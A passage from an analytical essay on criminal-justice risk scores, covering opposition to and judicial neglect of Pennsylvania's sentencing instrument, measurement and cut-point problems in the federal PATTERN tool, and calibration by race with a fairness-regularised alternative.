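Above all, many critics did not want a score at all. Pruss counts more than 100 testimonies between 2017 and 2019, nearly all of them negative. The main objections were:

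- **Race.** Pennsylvania imprisoned Black people at about nine times the rate of White people. Critics said that a score based on criminal records would carry the effects of unequal policing into sentencing.
- **Purpose.** Opponents feared that judges would use a score meant to find candidates for lighter punishment to justify harsher ones.
- **Workload.** County probation offices would have to write more reports without more money. The Commission expected about 9,750 such cases a year and estimated that assessments would rise by 11% if counties moved existing ones to before sentencing.

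The Pennsylvania Bar Association's delegates voted unanimously to recommend rejection. WITF (2019) reported that Dean Beer, a chief public defender, wanted the legislature to repeal the mandate and doubted that a compromise was possible. A week after the Commission's vote, legislators introduced *House Bill No. 1799* (Pennsylvania General Assembly, 2019) to repeal the mandate. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, had submitted comments in June and November 2018 and followed them in August 2019 with *Revisions to the Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2019).

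Todd Stephens, the Commission's vice-chair, told WITF, "At some point you keep relitigating the same issues." Goldrosen and Strange (2025), in *Legitimacy and Risk Assessment at Sentencing*, find the same themes in the testimony: procedural fairness, racial bias, gender discrimination and due process. They recommend that policymakers engage carefully with the public, explain their methods and build in procedural checks.

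A certified score might have narrowed some of these disputes. The Commission could have shown, for example, how much accuracy each contested factor added after the points for the other factors were refitted. But optimal points will not change the mind of someone who thinks it wrong to sentence people based on what others with similar records did.

The delay did some good. The ACLU of Pennsylvania opposed the score throughout but called the adopted version "far better than the earlier versions". Among other changes, the Commission had dropped the risk labels that judges would have seen and a plan for probation officers to do a second risk assessment. If a faster method had let the Commission adopt the 2015 or 2017 version, critics would have lost the chance to win these changes.

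### Why judges ignored the score

Earlier versions of Pennsylvania's instrument would have given judges a summary with the person's total score, the reoffending rates and the risk category. The adopted version prints "Additional Information Recommended" on the sentencing form if the person is at low or high risk, according to Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument recommendation-general*. The additional information is usually a pre-sentence report, which describes the person's background and circumstances.

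The note has the same wording for people at opposite ends of the scale. About 18% of people are at low risk and 4% at high risk, so roughly four in five of those with the note are at low risk. If 16% of the low-risk group reoffend, as in the Carnegie Mellon review, and everyone in the high-risk group does, the rate among people with the note is (18 × 16% + 4 × 100%) / 22, or 31%. That is still below the overall rate of 33%, so a judge who took the note as a warning would usually be wrong.

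Some judges may well take it that way. One told Pruss that the words could raise "some concern about how dangerous the defendant is". The Commission removed the labels to prevent prejudice, but the note may now make judges suspicious of people whom the score rates as unusually safe.

In practice few judges looked at it. Pruss interviewed 15 criminal court judges in five counties, along with probation officers and Commission staff. Only two of the judges said that they regularly consulted the score, and neither could remember a case in which it had affected whether they ordered a report. Five called it useless or worthless. The judges gave several reasons:

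- They already had settled habits. Some ordered a report after every trial, some only in serious cases and some almost never.
- Nearly half found the reports themselves unhelpful, because they could learn the same things by talking to the defendant.
- Many did not know where on the form the note appeared. One phoned a supervising judge during the interview to check that the county used the score at all.
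- A report can take 60 days or longer. A low-risk defendant who is waiting in jail for a short sentence could spend more time there because of it.

The pandemic also disrupted the training that the Commission had planned for the first half of 2020.

Only 17% of the 86 judges whom Pruss contacted took part. Pruss had also joined campaigns against surveillance and prison technology, and disclosed this in the paper. But the judges who agreed to an interview were probably more interested in risk scores than most, so the sample likely overstates how much judges use them. The Commission's own 2021 analysis also found that the score had not changed how often judges ordered reports or how they sentenced people.

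Over half of the judges wanted different information, such as risk categories, an account of how the score worked, or evidence about which sentences reduce reoffending. Four were keen supporters of other risk tools, so distrust of statistics does not explain the result. The Commission had proposed showing judges the categories and the rates, but dropped them because critics feared that labels would sway sentences. That compromise made the score acceptable enough to adopt, but it also removed much of the information judges might have used.

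Scores that do influence judges may affect defendants unevenly. Pruss cites research from Kentucky, where judges overrode recommendations for leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar White ones. In Virginia, sentences differed sharply between people just above and just below the low-risk cut point, although their risks must have been similar. Pruss concludes that such tools cost a lot, achieve little and should no longer be used. The Pennsylvania evidence supports the claims that the state's score cost a lot and achieved little, but the version studied gave judges almost nothing to act on, so we can infer little from it about what a more informative score would do.

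The regulation requires the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing to revalidate the score every three years, and the Commission lists a completed revalidation among its publications. Low use makes a revalidation easier to interpret, because a score that judges ignore can hardly change the outcomes it predicts. But a revalidation cannot show whether the score is useful, because even a perfectly calibrated score can produce notes that nobody reads.

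### PATTERN's measurement errors

The United States government built a risk score for federal prisoners much faster. The First Step Act became law in December 2018 and required the Federal Bureau of Prisons to assess every prisoner's risk and needs. By January 2021 the Justice Department had a working tool, the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs (PATTERN), and a published review of it. PATTERN is a custom points score like Pennsylvania's, so custom development need not take ten years.

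*Tailoring to a mandate* (Hamilton et al., 2022) describes how researchers developed PATTERN using data on 222,970 people released between 2009 and 2015. The tool scores men and women separately and gives each person one total for reoffending in general and another for violent reoffending. These totals place prisoners in one of four risk levels: minimum, low, medium or high. Prisoners normally need to be at minimum or low risk to use the time credits they earn towards an earlier release.

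The points show some of the simplifications described earlier. On the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *Male PATTERN Form*, age and criminal history earn these points towards the general total:

| Age | Points | Criminal history points | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 60 | 0 | 0–1 | 0 |
| 51–60 | 7 | 2–3 | 8 |
| 41–50 | 14 | 4–6 | 16 |
| 30–40 | 21 | 7–9 | 24 |
| 26–29 | 28 | 10–12 | 32 |
| Under 26 | 35 | Over 12 | 40 |

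Each step in age is worth 7 points and each step in criminal history is worth 8. The bands differ so much in width that risk is very unlikely to rise by the same amount from each one to the next. The developers had enough records to estimate each band separately, but equal steps are easier to explain.

In January 2021 the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, reported discrepancies in some of the measures used to create PATTERN. The institute's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* presents the results of further work on these discrepancies by outside consultants and Bureau of Prisons staff.

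An exact solver would have certified the points as optimal for the mismeasured data. People found the problem by checking the measures against the Bureau's records, which they had reason to do because the act requires a public review every year. Under Pennsylvania's three-year cycle, such an error would have stayed in place longer.

Correcting a score creates further work, because a total can be interpreted only with the cut points for its version. The Federal Bureau of Prisons' *Cut Points Used for PATTERN v. 1.3* sets the start of the high level for men at 55 points on the general score. The Bureau's *FSA Cut Points*, which gives no version number, sets it at 44. A man with 50 points is at medium risk under the first and high risk under the second. Anyone who reviews a prisoner's level, including the prisoner, needs to know which version produced it.

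The annual reviews also lag behind the prison population. The fourth review, by the National Institute of Justice, tests PATTERN on people who left prison in fiscal year 2019, because reviewers need three years of follow-up and then time for analysis. Most of those people left before prisons used the tool, so the results are a clean test of prediction but show little about how the tool works now that it affects release.

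### Calibration by race

The First Step Act also calls for reviewers to test whether PATTERN is neutral by race and ethnicity. The U.S. Department of Justice (2024) found that PATTERN predicted accurately in all five groups examined, but that its general scores overpredicted risk for Black, Hispanic and Asian people relative to White people, who reoffended more often at the same score.

A score is calibrated by race if people with the same total have the same observed risk whatever their race. For Black and White people, the condition is

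$$P(\text{event} \mid s, \text{Black}) = P(\text{event} \mid s, \text{White}) \quad\text{for every total } s.$$

A table of risks can be perfectly calibrated overall and still fail this test. Suppose 1,000 people have the same total score, and 300 of the 600 White people (50%) and 160 of the 400 Black people (40%) are rearrested. The observed risk is 46%, so a table that lists 46% has no calibration error at that total. Yet it overstates the risk for Black people by 6 percentage points and understates the risk for White people by 4.

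The AUC does not detect this either, because a score can rank people well within each group even when the same total corresponds to different risks in different groups. The developers also cannot fix it by changing a single risk table. They could print one table for each race, but two people with identical answers would then get different stated risks because of their race, which many people would find worse than the original problem. The alternative is to change the points so that the same total means the same risk in each group.

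Hester, Ridgeway and Labrecque (2025) tried this in *Fairness Regularized Risk Assessment Models*, a presentation to the American Society of Criminology. Most developers fit a model for accuracy and check it for fairness afterwards. Hester and colleagues put both aims into one objective:

$$\min_{\beta}\; 2n \times \text{loss}(\beta) + \theta\, F(\beta)$$

The first part is the logistic loss multiplied by twice the number of people. The second is a penalty for poor calibration by race, and $\theta$ sets how much it counts. To find $F$ for a given set of coefficients, the computer

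1. calculates everyone's score;
2. fits a second regression that predicts rearrest from a flexible curve of the score, with extra terms that let the curve differ for Black people;
3. tests how much those extra terms improve the fit.

If they improve it hardly at all, $F$ is close to zero and the same score means about the same risk in both groups.

Without further limits, the search for equal calibration can produce strange weights, such as ones that lower the stated risk for people with a more serious criminal history. Hester and colleagues therefore required the stated risk to rise with criminal history and fall with participation in rehabilitation programmes. These are operational constraints, like the doctors' rule that an earlier seizure must not lower the risk.

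They report that calibration within racial groups improved. The cost in ranking was small:

| Group | AUC, PATTERN | AUC, fairness-regularised model | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.01 |
| Hispanic | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| Black | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| White | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| Asian | 0.84 | 0.84 | none |
| Native American | 0.70 | 0.70 | none |

An overall loss of 0.01 in AUC seems modest, and is smaller than many of the losses from careless cutting and rounding. However, the penalty as Hester and Labrecque present it has terms only for Black people, although the 2024 review also found overprediction for Hispanic and Asian people. Hispanic people had the largest fall in AUC. The new model also has no certificate, so different weights might give the same calibration with a smaller loss. Since Hester and Labrecque were the consultants for the government's annual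 review of PATTERN, it would be useful for someone else to test their alternative.

Hester and colleagues conclude that forcing perfect calibration would reduce the model to giving everyone the average rearrest rate, which they call "perfectly fair, but no risk assessment". This is generally wrong by their own definition, because if rearrest rates differ between groups, a single risk for everyone is too high for one group and too low for another. A score can also be calibrated by race and still distinguish between people, provided its factors account for the differences between groups. Their presentation includes an example from another federal risk tool, the PCRA. In a 2016 study of it by Skeem and Lowenkamp, Black and White people with the same score had similar rearrest rates.

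A score that is equally calibrated on rearrest for Black and White people also may not be equally calibrated on crime, because arrests are an imperfect measure of crime. If police are more likely to arrest Black people than White people for the same behaviour, a Black person with the same stated risk as a White person would be less likely to commit a crime. Pennsylvania's switch to reconviction removes only the arrests that don't lead to a conviction.
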